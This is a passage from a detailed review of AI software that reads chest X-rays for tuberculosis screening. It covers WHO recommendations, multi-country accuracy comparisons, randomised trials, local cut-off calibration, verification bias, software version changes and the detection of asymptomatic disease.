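The panel concluded from the overlapping ranges for software and people that there was little difference between them. The overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ranges this wide would overlap even if the software were clearly worse than the human reader at every site. On the other hand, the people in the evaluations were probably better than many who read X-rays in poor countries, where general practitioners without radiology training often do this work. WHO therefore thought the comparison might underestimate the software.

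WHO's resulting recommendation is that software "may be used in place of human readers" for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. It is conditional, so countries decide whether it suits their circumstances, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It covers only frontal digital X-rays and tuberculosis in the lungs. As a drawback, the panel noted that a radiologist looking for tuberculosis might notice a tumour, but WHO had no data on how well the software detected other diseases.

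### Five products in Dhaka

The largest independent comparison from this period took place in Bangladesh. *An evaluation of five AI products for TB screening and triaging* (2020, revised 2021), by Qin and another team, covered 23,954 people aged 15 and over, recruited consecutively at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Five commercial products, none of them trained on these images, and a group of three Bangladeshi radiologists read every X-ray. Everyone also had an Xpert result, which served as the reference standard.

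All five products outperformed the radiologists. Their AUCs were 0.91 for qXR, 0.90 for CAD4TB, 0.89 for Lunit and 0.85 for the Chinese products InferRead DR and JF CXR-1. At a sensitivity of 90%, qXR had a specificity of 74%, which met WHO's target. Each product could have halved the number of Xpert tests while detecting more than 90% of cases. All of them did worse in older people and in people with previous tuberculosis.

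Two smaller studies of people with symptoms gave similar results. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a study in Karachi tested qXR and CAD4TB on 2,370 adults. Its reference standard was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from sputum. Both products had a sensitivity of 93%, and specificity was 75% for qXR and 69% for CAD4TB. The other study tested a newer version of CAD4TB on 1,392 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. Almost half of them had HIV, which can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. At 90% sensitivity, the software's specificity was 68%.

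### Twelve products in South Africa

The 2024 comparison by Qin and colleagues tested the software on screening, which is harder. Its images came from a national survey in 2017–2019, in which staff X-rayed 35,191 people and asked them about symptoms. Those with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray gave sputum for Xpert and culture tests. Among people with usable records, the researchers included all 258 with confirmed tuberculosis and a random sample of 516 without it.

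They invited 13 companies, three of which declined, and two more companies joined later. The team ran the software itself, and the developers saw only four sample files, which the team then left out. The table gives the results, with each cut-off set as close as possible to 90% sensitivity:

| Product | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.90 | 68% |
| Nexus | 0.90 | 67% |
| qXR | 0.88 | 62% |
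| JF CXR-2 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Xvision | 0.86 | 59% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 61% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 56% |
| InferRead | 0.84–0.86 | 55% |
| Genki | 0.84–0.86 | 55% |
| TiSepX-TB | below 0.80 | 48% |
| XrayAME | below 0.80 | 37% |
| RADIFY | below 0.80 | 33% |

The closest RADIFY came to the sensitivity target was 83%. In a group of 9,000 people, 180 of them with tuberculosis, screening with Lunit's software would require about 3,000 sputum tests to find 162 cases, while screening with RADIFY would require about 6,100 tests to find 149. None of the twelve products reached 70% specificity at this setting, although the margins of error for Lunit and Nexus included 70%.

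The products ranked differently than they did in Dhaka. The same version of CAD4TB was second of five in Dhaka but in the middle group in this study, while Lunit rose from third to first. A buyer therefore can't rely on a ranking from another country. Small differences within the table may also be due to chance, since the team calculated that it needed 291 cases to tell the products apart and had only 258.

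Scars from earlier tuberculosis caused the clearest errors. At a cut-off of 0.5, qXR correctly cleared 87% of uninfected people who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. Every product except RADIFY also did worse in people aged 55 and over. AUCs were generally lower in people with HIV, but the differences were not statistically significant, and only 65 people in the sample had both infections.

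The survey's own doctors judged X-rays to be suggestive of tuberculosis in 93% of people with the disease and 61% of people without it. Their specificity was therefore about 39%, well below Lunit's 68% at a similar sensitivity. This rough comparison exaggerates the software's advantage. One way people entered the sample was by having an X-ray that these doctors read as abnormal, so the doctors' false alarms are over-represented.

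### Why these results are more trustworthy than the COVID-19 results

The COVID-19 networks could often tell ill people from healthy ones by the source of the image. In Dhaka, people with and without tuberculosis came to the same three centres, and in South Africa they took part in the same survey. Recognising a hospital's lettering or the make of an X-ray machine would therefore have helped a network little, though it could still have helped if one site had both more tuberculosis and a different machine, as at Mount Sinai.

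The people without tuberculosis were also a more realistic comparison group than the healthy people or small children in many COVID-19 studies. In South Africa, most people without tuberculosis had X-rays that a doctor had found suspicious, so the software had to distinguish tuberculosis from scars and other lung disease. This helps explain why the specificities look modest. In an ordinary village, where most people have clear lungs, the software would probably raise false alarms for a smaller share of people without tuberculosis than it did here.

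The companies handed over finished products and had no control over the test, which researchers ran on images the companies had never seen. Researchers have since run several such external tests on many of the tuberculosis products in different countries, whereas most of the COVID-19 papers in the Cambridge review reported none.

Xpert and culture are also better reference standards than a radiologist's opinion, but they miss some cases. In the South African sample, 61 people were positive on culture but not on Xpert, and others were positive only on Xpert, so the researchers counted a person as ill if either test was positive. Because the survey did not take sputum from people with neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, verification bias probably makes the measured sensitivity too high.

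Tuberculosis is also easier to detect on X-rays than COVID-19 because it usually develops over months and often leaves visible damage, whereas many people with COVID-19 had normal lungs on the day of their swab. Less is also claimed for tuberculosis software, which only has to rank people sensibly for a sputum test that will correct most of its false alarms.

### The six products of 2025

The 2021 recommendation covered other brands only if outside testing showed they were not inferior to the three products WHO had reviewed. WHO did not say at the time who would do this testing, and new products and versions kept appearing. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit their software for an independent evaluation.

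FIND, a Geneva organisation that develops and tests diagnostics, ran the software on its own collection of images. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five of WHO's regions, which FIND does not share with developers. Secrecy matters more than it would in a single study because FIND can reuse the images to test later versions of the software. If a company obtained the images and trained on them, every later result would suffer from data leakage.

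WHO's advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics considered FIND's results in January 2025. In June, WHO approved six products that met its performance standards for people aged 15 and over, according to the announcement reprinted in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) by EATG, a European organisation of people affected by HIV. WHO repeated in the announcement that anyone the software flags needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

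The full statement, WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), reports FIND's results separately for screening in the community and in health facilities. This is useful because a product can meet the standard in a clinic, where disease is often advanced, but not in a village. The announcement did not name the six products, but one is from DeepTek, a company in Pune, India. BioSpectrum India's *DeepTek AI solution gains WHO recommendation in global fight against TB* (2025) reports that DeepTek's product met the standard for both uses.

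DeepTek's case also shows that WHO approval does not guarantee high specificity. Version 20.12 of its program, Genki, had a specificity of 55% in the South African comparison, well below the 70% target. FIND may have tested a newer version, but WHO's 2021 rule compared new products with the three original ones, whose specificity in screening had ranged from 23% to 66%. A product could therefore satisfy the rule and still flag nearly half of the people without tuberculosis in some populations.

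WHO still treats the recommendation as conditional. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* sets out what a manufacturer must show for prequalification, a separate process that puts medical devices on a WHO list. Auditors check whether listed products still comply, and WHO removes those that do not. In August 2025, WHO replaced its 2014 targets for screening tests with new ones for three types of tool, based partly on modelling of costs and performance (WHO, 2025).

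### Children under 15

None of WHO's decisions covers children under 15. The 2021 recommendation set that limit, WHO (2022) repeated it in a guideline on tuberculosis in children and adolescents, and the 2025 approvals kept it. None of the twelve products in the South African comparison was licensed for people under 15, and the survey had not included anyone that young.

A network trained on adults may mistake normal childhood anatomy for disease, but this is difficult to test. Young children often can't cough up sputum, and the samples they do produce often contain too few bacteria to detect. Researchers therefore struggle to establish which children have tuberculosis, so they cannot reliably measure the software's sensitivity or specificity. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) describes the evidence on both accuracy and clinical benefit in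 children as insufficient.

Some programmes have used the software on children anyway. *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB* reports on 94,694 people aged four and over whom health workers in eight Nigerian states screened between January and September 2022. The study gives the number of cases the programme found, but not how many children with tuberculosis the software missed.

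### Whether patients do better

Accurate software helps patients only if the people it flags take a sputum test and start treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. The best way to measure this is to randomly assign patients to care with or without the software.

MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, tested computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis at a busy clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. They randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to one of three groups. The first received the clinic's usual care. Staff offered the second an HIV test and help starting HIV treatment, and offered the third the same plus an X-ray that CAD4TB version 5 scored on the spot. People with a score of 45 or more gave sputum for an Xpert test at the clinic. After 56 days, the researchers looked for tuberculosis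 in everyone they could reach.

| Outcome | Usual care (473) | HIV testing (492) | HIV testing and X-ray software (497) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started tuberculosis treatment by day 56 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis on day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

People in the software group started treatment at nearly three times the rate of those in usual care (hazard ratio 2.86). The 95% confidence interval was 1.04 to 7.87, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The researchers had expected about 17% of participants to start treatment, but only 1–3% did, and the median of 11 days comes from five people. The software group had no fewer missed cases than the usual care group (last row), but with two cases in each, the trial could not have detected a difference.

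The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software. The third group also had an X-ray, a same-day Xpert test on site and study staff to guide them, none of which the clinic otherwise reliably provided. A radiologist also read the X-rays remotely, and staff called back patients with abnormal findings. A fourth group, with the same services but a human reader on site, would have isolated the software's contribution. The trial does support the package as a whole, in which the software gave an immediate reading without a radiologist in the clinic.

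The software also saved few tests. It flagged 305 (68%) of the 448 people who had a usable result. Of those flagged, 279 gave sputum, 12 of whom had tuberculosis, and the other 26 did not complete the test. Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation, tells activists to press for testing everyone who screens positive, since the software's findings are wasted when people drop out between screening and testing. The package cost about $20 more per person than usual care, and MacPherson and colleagues estimated no chance that it was cost-effective at $1,200 per year of healthy life gained, roughly three times Malawi's annual income per head. They noted that some benefits might appear only after the trial's 56 days.

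Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) report the newest large trial in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*. They X-rayed 20,023 adults, most of them without symptoms, in villages and neighbourhoods in Lesotho and South Africa, and compared two ways of using CAD4TB version 7 in the same people. In one, everyone who scored above a cut-off took an Xpert sputum test. In the other, people with middling scores first had a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and took the Xpert test only if their level was raised. The researchers hoped the blood test would reduce the number of expensive sputum tests without missing many cases.

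The version with the blood test missed too many cases. The two approaches together found 73 people with tuberculosis. The software alone found 69 of them, and the software with the blood test found 60. The software alone also cost less, at $5,454 per case against $7,486. Reither and colleagues estimate that giving everyone an Xpert test would find more cases than the software alone but cost more per case. The trial can help a programme that has already decided to use software choose between the two approaches, but it had no group without software and did not measure whether fewer people became seriously ill or died.

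Scott (2025) reports that software did not meet WHO's target in community screening and led to fewer diagnoses, but that it might still save money with a strategy suited to the setting. *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB* describes a randomised trial in Uganda that counts the people who start treatment across whole districts around health centres. The trial compares places to screen rather than screening with and without software, because qXR reads every participant's X-ray.

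A trial in Viet Nam comes closer to testing what the software itself contributes. Freundeskreis Für Internationale Tuberkulosehilfe, a charity, planned 80 community screening events in three provinces to compare software triage with on-site radiologists. The trial's registry entry lists it as completed. The charity reasoned that software might be easier to accept as support for radiologists than as a replacement.

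It is unclear whether radiologists would act on the software's results. Cao and colleagues tested JF CXR-1 on 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in China, using an expert panel's X-ray readings as the reference standard. The software detected 92% of the cases the experts identified, while local radiologists detected 33%. Its specificity was lower, at 95% against 99%. The software flagged 226 people for tuberculosis whom the local radiologists had not. The experts judged that at least 45 of them had active tuberculosis on the X-ray, but the radiologists changed their diagnosis for only 30 after seeing the software's results.

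## Tuberculosis software in screening programmes: cut-off scores, untested people and new versions

After WHO approves a product, each health programme still has to decide the score at which to send a person for a sputum test. A lower cut-off finds more of the people with tuberculosis but uses more laboratory tests. To judge whether the extra tests are worthwhile, a programme needs to know how many people below its cut-off have tuberculosis, but programmes rarely test those people.

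### 52,835 people in Uganda

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening study that used an unusually low cut-off. Between June 2022 and March 2024, the team X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. Version 3.2 of qXR scored each X-ray from 0 to 1 on the spot, and people who scored above the cut-off gave sputum for an Xpert test. The team started with the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later.

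| qXR score | People with a valid Xpert result | Positive | Tests per positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 1,148 | 272 (23.7%) | 4 |
| 0.5–0.89 | 1,482 | 55 (3.7%) | 27 |
| 0.2–0.49 | 2,421 | 38 (1.6%) | 64 |
| 0.1–0.19 | 2,166 | 17 (0.8%) | 127 |

The score ranks people well, but it is not a probability, since fewer than 6% of the people who scored between 0.8 and 0.89 had a positive test.

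The other 43,886 people, 83% of everyone screened, scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum. Nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis, so the researchers assumed a rate. Their main analysis used 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that offered Xpert to everyone. They also tried rates up to 0.3%, the estimated share of all Ugandans who would test positive.

The assumed rate matters because the untested group is so large. If 0.1% of the untested people had tuberculosis, that is about 44 people. Adding them to the 382 people who tested positive gives 426 cases, of which the software caught 90%. If the rate was 0.3%, about 132 untested people were ill, and the software caught only 382 of 514 cases, or 74%. Sung and colleagues' calculation, which leaves out people screened before the last change of cut-off, gives 89.9% and 74.5%. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

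WHO's 2025 targets for a high-sensitivity screening test are at least 90% sensitivity and at least 60% specificity. A cut-off near 0.1 meets these targets at the lower rate but falls far short at the higher rate, where reaching 90% sensitivity would mean testing people with almost clear X-rays, who make up most of the population.

The lower rate seems more likely, since only 0.8% of tests were positive among people scoring 0.1 to 0.19. But 41% of the people scoring below 0.1 reported a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss, and the team had chosen neighbourhoods where it expected a lot of tuberculosis. Testing a random sample of the low scorers would show which rate is closer to the truth, but the sample would have to be large. Among 5,000 people, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 5 cases and a rate of 0.3% about 15. Testing that many people would take more than two-thirds as many tests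 as the whole study used.

### The same gap in other surveys

The missing sputum results are an example of verification bias, which affects most tuberculosis screening studies because testing everyone's sputum costs too much. In the Kenyan survey behind *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, researchers had usable X-rays of 61,848 people but sputum results for only 8,966. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of how tuberculosis software performs in different groups, cite a survey in Lesotho in which estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers treated untested people.

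Besides making sensitivity look too high, the bias can make specificity look too low. This happens if researchers exclude healthy people with clear X-rays, because the software most easily identifies those people as negative. Three earlier evaluations of qXR version 3, including the South African comparison by Qin and colleagues, found specificities from just under 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%. They counted only people with sputum results, nearly all of whom had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The Ugandan estimate, which includes everyone, is 83.6% at a similar sensitivity. Much of that gap comes from who was counted, so it is weak evidence that the software improved.

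Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, measured the effect within one survey. Of 9,869 people in rural South Africa, half had no sputum result. The researchers calculated the accuracy of CAD4TB version 7 at a single cut-off in several ways:

| Treatment of people without a sputum result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
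| Left out | 90% | 55% |
| Counted as free of tuberculosis | 90% | 65% |
| Results estimated for those the survey should have tested, the rest counted as free of tuberculosis | 86% | 65% |
| Results estimated for everyone | 72% | 65% |

The first two rows have the same sensitivity because neither adds any ill people to the count. The last two rows use estimates for missing results, based on tested people with similar recorded characteristics. Doing this for everyone probably counts too many untested people as ill, since people qualified for testing because they had symptoms or suspicious X-rays. Keter and colleagues consider the resulting sensitivity of 72% an underestimate.

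The researchers preferred a statistical model that treats every test as fallible and infers who is ill from the pattern of results across all of them. The model's estimate of the software's sensitivity was about 89%, but under one set of assumptions the true figure could lie anywhere between 55% and 98%. The estimates of specificity hardly varied once the untested people were included. In simulated data, where the researchers knew who was ill, counting untested people as healthy distorted the estimates of prevalence and specificity only slightly, as long as fewer than 3% of people had tuberculosis. The specificity reported in such studies is therefore more trustworthy than the sensitivity.

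Even people who give sputum may be misclassified. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, more thorough testing found 23 existing cases, but a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of them. Some of the software's apparent false positives are therefore real cases that the laboratory missed.

### What a lower cut-off costs

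Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 80 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software performs as it did in Uganda, with 0.1% of low scorers assumed to be ill.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a sputum test | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | about 580 | about 63 | about 17 |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | about 1,700 | about 72 | about 8 |

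At a cut-off of 0.5, the programme uses about 9 tests for each case it finds. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 takes another 1,120 tests and finds about 9 more cases, or roughly 130 tests per extra case. The raw counts from the whole Uganda study are a little more favourable. Of the 4,587 people who scored between 0.1 and 0.49 and had a valid result, 55 tested positive, or one in 83.

Whether finding one more case justifies 80 to 130 tests depends on what else the laboratory could use those tests for. If it can handle only 600 tests for every 10,000 people screened, a cut-off of 0.1 would create a backlog and delay results for the people most likely to be ill. Sung and colleagues recommend considering lower cut-offs where a programme has the resources.

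### Setting the cut-off locally

A programme cannot safely copy a cut-off from another country. An earlier evaluation had reported that CAD4TB version 7 reached 90% sensitivity at a cut-off of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, but Qin and colleagues found that the same version at that cut-off detected only 64% of cases in South Africa. A programme also cannot apply one product's cut-off to another. Detecting about 90% of the South African cases required a cut-off of 0.07 with Lunit's software and 0.48 with Nexus.

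WHO therefore advises programmes to set their own cut-off scores. Its 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, says the choice should reflect the local setting, intended use, screening goals and acceptable cost. It includes a study protocol in which a programme X-rays a sample of people and compares their scores with laboratory results. An online tool then calculates the missed cases, unnecessary tests and costs at each possible cut-off. Programmes can also use it to look for separate cut-offs for particular groups.

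Such a study takes time, money and trained staff. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe a simpler method, which Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The team first ran CAD4TB version 7 on 641 X-rays taken before it introduced the software. Radiologists had sent 35% of those people for an Xpert test, and a cut-off of 27 would have selected the same share. The team started with a slightly lower cut-off of 25 to miss fewer cases.

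The laboratory could take about 30 samples a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, so it could test no more than about 35% of them. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later the staff found that only 1.5% of people scoring 28 to 31 tested positive, and they raised the cut-off again, to 32. They estimated that this saved 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter of the total.

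Over a year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 with tuberculosis. The method suits programmes limited mainly by laboratory capacity, and interviews with staff suggest that being able to adjust the cut-off increased their trust in the software. The total number of cases the software missed is unknown, because people who scored below the cut-off gave sputum only if they had symptoms. The sensitivity of 96–97% that Carnimeo and colleagues report is therefore too high.

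### Age, sex, earlier tuberculosis and HIV

A single cut-off does not account for differences in people's risk of tuberculosis. In Uganda, 1.2% of the men and 0.3% of the women tested positive. People aged 40 and over tested positive at about the same rate as younger people, but 26% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group. Sung and colleagues attribute the older group's higher scores to other lung conditions, including old, undiagnosed tuberculosis. The same score is therefore more likely to indicate tuberculosis in a young man than in an older woman.

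Sung and colleagues calculated the score at which about 2% of each group would test positive, which was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. They compared these four cut-offs with a single cut-off of 0.65, which had the same specificity of 96.1%. The four cut-offs raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%, which means finding one or two more cases among 80 people with tuberculosis for about the same number of tests. Using them would take almost no extra work, since programmes already record age and sex. But the cut-offs were chosen and tested on the same people, which tends to overstate the gain. A version based on a 1% chance of a positive test gained 1.6 percentage points, which could be random variation.

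Separate cut-offs help less with people who have had tuberculosis before, because their scars cause false alarms at any useful cut-off. In the South African comparison, qXR needed a cut-off of 0.14 to catch 90% of cases among people who had never had tuberculosis before, and 0.34 among those who had. Even at these cut-offs, its specificity was 66% in the first group and 33% in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an older one if the clinic has kept it, since a scar should look the same in both.

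For people with HIV, the greater danger is a missed case, because tuberculosis often looks less typical on an X-ray when HIV is advanced. Evidence is mixed on whether the software is less sensitive in people with HIV. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of individual patient data from several studies, in which sensitivity was 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV for older versions of CAD4TB and qXR, but no lower for Lunit. In the Zambian test, Google's network had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 65% in people with HIV, compared with 90% and 72% in people without it. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, the original report on the survey that Keter's team reanalysed, found that HIV made no difference to CAD4TB's performance.

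Studies of the general population may include few people with advanced HIV, which could explain some of the disagreement. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* describes 238 such patients in Maputo, Mozambique. The software classified 143 of them as normal, but doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 43 of those. Laboratory tests confirmed only 8 of the 43 diagnoses, so doctors may have treated some people who did not have the disease. Even 8 confirmed cases among 143 people are too many for a normal score to be reassuring. WHO recommends a molecular test and a urine test for people with HIV who have symptoms, a positive screening result, serious illness or advanced disease. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low software score should never delay these tests.

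### When the manufacturer updates the software

Companies retrain their products and release new versions under the same name. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a cut-off score that a programme has already chosen. They ran versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 on the same X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive Xpert test.

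The newer version ranked people slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76. It also gave much higher scores, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Changing the version while keeping the old cut-off therefore had much the same effect as lowering the cut-off:

| Version and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
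| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the update and changed nothing else would have sent 36% more people for testing and found 17 more cases, with 34 extra tests for each additional case. That might be worthwhile for a laboratory with spare capacity, but it would be an unexpected burden on one without it. After the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally well.

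The higher AUC did not help at this setting because most of the improvement was at cut-offs too high for screening, which catch only 25–75% of cases. Among people with earlier tuberculosis, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but most of that improvement was also at these high cut-offs.

The 36% increase might not hold in a whole population, because almost everyone in the test set had an X-ray that a radiologist had already judged suspicious. The original programme X-rayed 30,135 people, and about 27,000 of them never took an Xpert test. Many of those people would have had low scores, and the study cannot show how many would move from below the old cut-off to above it with the new version.

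Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving programmes little guidance on what changes between versions. Chen and colleagues recommend running a new version alongside the old one before switching, and being able to go back, but Codlin and colleagues doubt that programmes will run two versions at once. A programme that stores its X-rays could instead rescore several hundred of them with the new version and choose the cut-off that refers the same share of people as before, as the Manila team did to match its radiologists. This would keep the number of sputum tests steady, but only laboratory results could show whether the new version misses different people.

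## Tuberculosis before symptoms and before disease: what the software can see

The programme that Sung and colleagues studied in Uganda X-rayed people whether or not they felt ill, because tuberculosis can damage the lungs long before it causes a cough. Some researchers also hope the software's score can identify people who will develop the disease later. There is fairly good evidence that the software finds existing disease in people without symptoms, but only weak evidence that it predicts future disease.

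### From infection to illness

Tuberculosis starts when a person breathes in the bacterium. Usually the immune system contains it, and the only trace is a positive skin or blood test. The lungs look normal and the person cannot infect anyone. In some people the bacteria multiply and damage the lungs, but these people report no symptoms. WHO calls this asymptomatic tuberculosis. Cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss may follow months or years later. The stages don't always come in this order. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, explain that the disease can also stay stable, fluctuate or shrink without treatment.

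The number of people counted in the middle stage depends on what researchers ask. A pooled analysis cited in that review estimated that 28% of adults with tuberculosis in community surveys had no symptoms and that 63% had no cough. In a Vietnamese screening study, 65% of people with confirmed tuberculosis reported no respiratory symptoms before learning their diagnosis, but only 18% did afterwards. Some people who seem symptom-free therefore have symptoms they have not noticed or mentioned.

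Finding people at this stage could reduce transmission, since they can release the bacterium without coughing. They also have no reason to see a doctor, so they may expose others for longer. Mendelsohn, Mulenga and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for asymptomatic tuberculosis among adults with household exposure to pulmonary tuberculosis*, cite models in which about half of people at this stage recover without developing symptoms, while the other half remain infectious and may become ill. In some models, people without symptoms account for more transmission than people with them. These estimates are very uncertain, and Ruhwald, Dagnew and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials*, consider the evidence on how much this stage contributes to transmission weak.

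Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* that much of what is known about test accuracy in screening comes from people with symptoms who sought care.

### 483 people who lived with a tuberculosis patient

The household contact study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, tested detection and prediction in the same people. Between 2014 and 2017, its researchers recruited 483 adults in Khayelitsha, a Cape Town township, who lived with someone whose tuberculosis was resistant to rifampicin, one of the main drugs. Such contacts were not offered preventive treatment under the guidelines at the time, so the researchers could observe who fell ill without it.

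Everyone had a chest X-ray and was asked for three sputum samples, whether or not they had symptoms. Most people inhaled a salty mist to help them cough up the samples, which a laboratory tested with both Xpert and culture. The researchers invited everyone back for new sputum tests after two to three years, and 307 people came. They also searched the provincial health records, which covered 97% of the group. The median follow-up was 4.6 years.

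At the start, 23 people had tuberculosis. Another 38 received the diagnosis later, half of them within two years. The researchers scored the first X-rays with CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit. The table gives the AUCs of the weakest and strongest product in each comparison, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Tuberculosis to detect | Cases | Weakest product | Strongest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, found by one routine sputum test | 7 | 0.85 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.89–1.00) |
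| All existing | 23 | 0.87 (0.77–0.96) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Diagnosed later | 38 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) | 0.65 (0.55–0.75) |

The products were good at finding existing disease, although the first row is based on only seven people. Their scores predicted later disease little better than guessing, and the interval for the weakest product includes 0.50. They predicted cases in the first year no better than cases after the second.

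The results at the manufacturers' recommended cut-offs show what happened to the people with high scores. The study gives most of these results as percentages, from which the following counts can be worked out:

| People with scores above the cut-off | qXR | Lunit |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 39 | 85 |
| Tuberculosis found by the routine sputum test | 5 | 6 |
| Tuberculosis found only by more thorough testing at the start | 8 | 14 |
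| Tuberculosis diagnosed later | 4 | 12 |
| No tuberculosis diagnosed | 22 | 53 |

Among people who did not have tuberculosis at the start, 15% of those qXR flagged developed it later, compared with 8% of those it did not flag. Lunit's figures were 18% and 7%. But on the first X-rays, qXR flagged only 4 of the 38 people who later developed tuberculosis, and Lunit flagged only 12.

Prediction was poor partly because the companies built these products to recognise existing tuberculosis, not to forecast it. Some people may also have caught the infection after the X-ray. Only 10 of the 32 later laboratory-confirmed cases were rifampicin-resistant, so most of the other 22 people probably caught the disease from someone other than the patient they lived with.

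Blood tests did no better than the software in 247 people who had neither HIV nor symptoms. For detecting existing tuberculosis, the software's AUCs were 0.90 to 0.98 and those of four blood tests were 0.58 to 0.78, though this subgroup had only six cases. For predicting later tuberculosis, the software's AUCs were 0.64 to 0.72 and those of the blood tests were 0.55 to 0.61. Combining a blood test with the software did not significantly improve either result.

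### What a more sensitive scan found

PET–CT is much more sensitive than a chest X-ray. It combines a CT scan with an injection of mildly radioactive sugar, which collects in inflamed tissue. Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026), in *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, gave this scan to 250 of the Khayelitsha contacts, none of whom had HIV or symptoms. Eighteen received treatment for tuberculosis over a median of 4.7 years:

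| First PET–CT scan | People | Diagnosed at the start | Diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions consistent with tuberculosis | 29 | 6 | 6 |
| Scars consistent with inactive tuberculosis | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Other lung lesions | 83 | 0 | 2 |
| Normal lungs | 108 | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 18 had suspicious lesions on the first scan, although two of the 14 had only scars that looked inactive. Six of the 18 already had tuberculosis that sputum tests could detect at the start. The other 12 were diagnosed later, after a median of 32 months, and eight of them had suspicious lesions on the first scan.

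Esmail and colleagues conclude that most tuberculosis diagnosed over the five years was already visible at the start. People with active-looking lesions were diagnosed at 28.5 times the rate of people with normal lungs (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 127.8). Local clinics sometimes had the scan reports when they decided whom to treat, which could have exaggerated the link, but it was similar when the researchers counted only culture-confirmed cases.

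However, 17 of the 29 people with active-looking lesions received no diagnosis in almost five years. Fourteen of the 29 had had tuberculosis before, and old damage can be hard to distinguish from new disease. Changes in the lesions were not a reliable guide either, because the lesions had improved between scans in three of the eight people who had a second scan and later needed treatment.

The disease also developed faster in some people. Two of the four patients without suspicious lesions had negative blood tests for infection at the start, yet one fell ill within 5 months and the other within 13. A single early scan is unlikely to identify such people, however good the software is.

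The researchers then compared the software's scores for the first X-rays with the PET–CT results. For detecting the 29 people with active-looking lesions, the AUC was 0.78 for CAD4TB, 0.80 for qXR and 0.82 for Lunit. The AUCs rose to 0.86–0.89 when the researchers counted only the 12 people who had suspicious lesions, active or inactive, and whose tuberculosis a laboratory confirmed at some point. Scores rose with the size of the largest lesion, so the software tended to miss the smallest ones.

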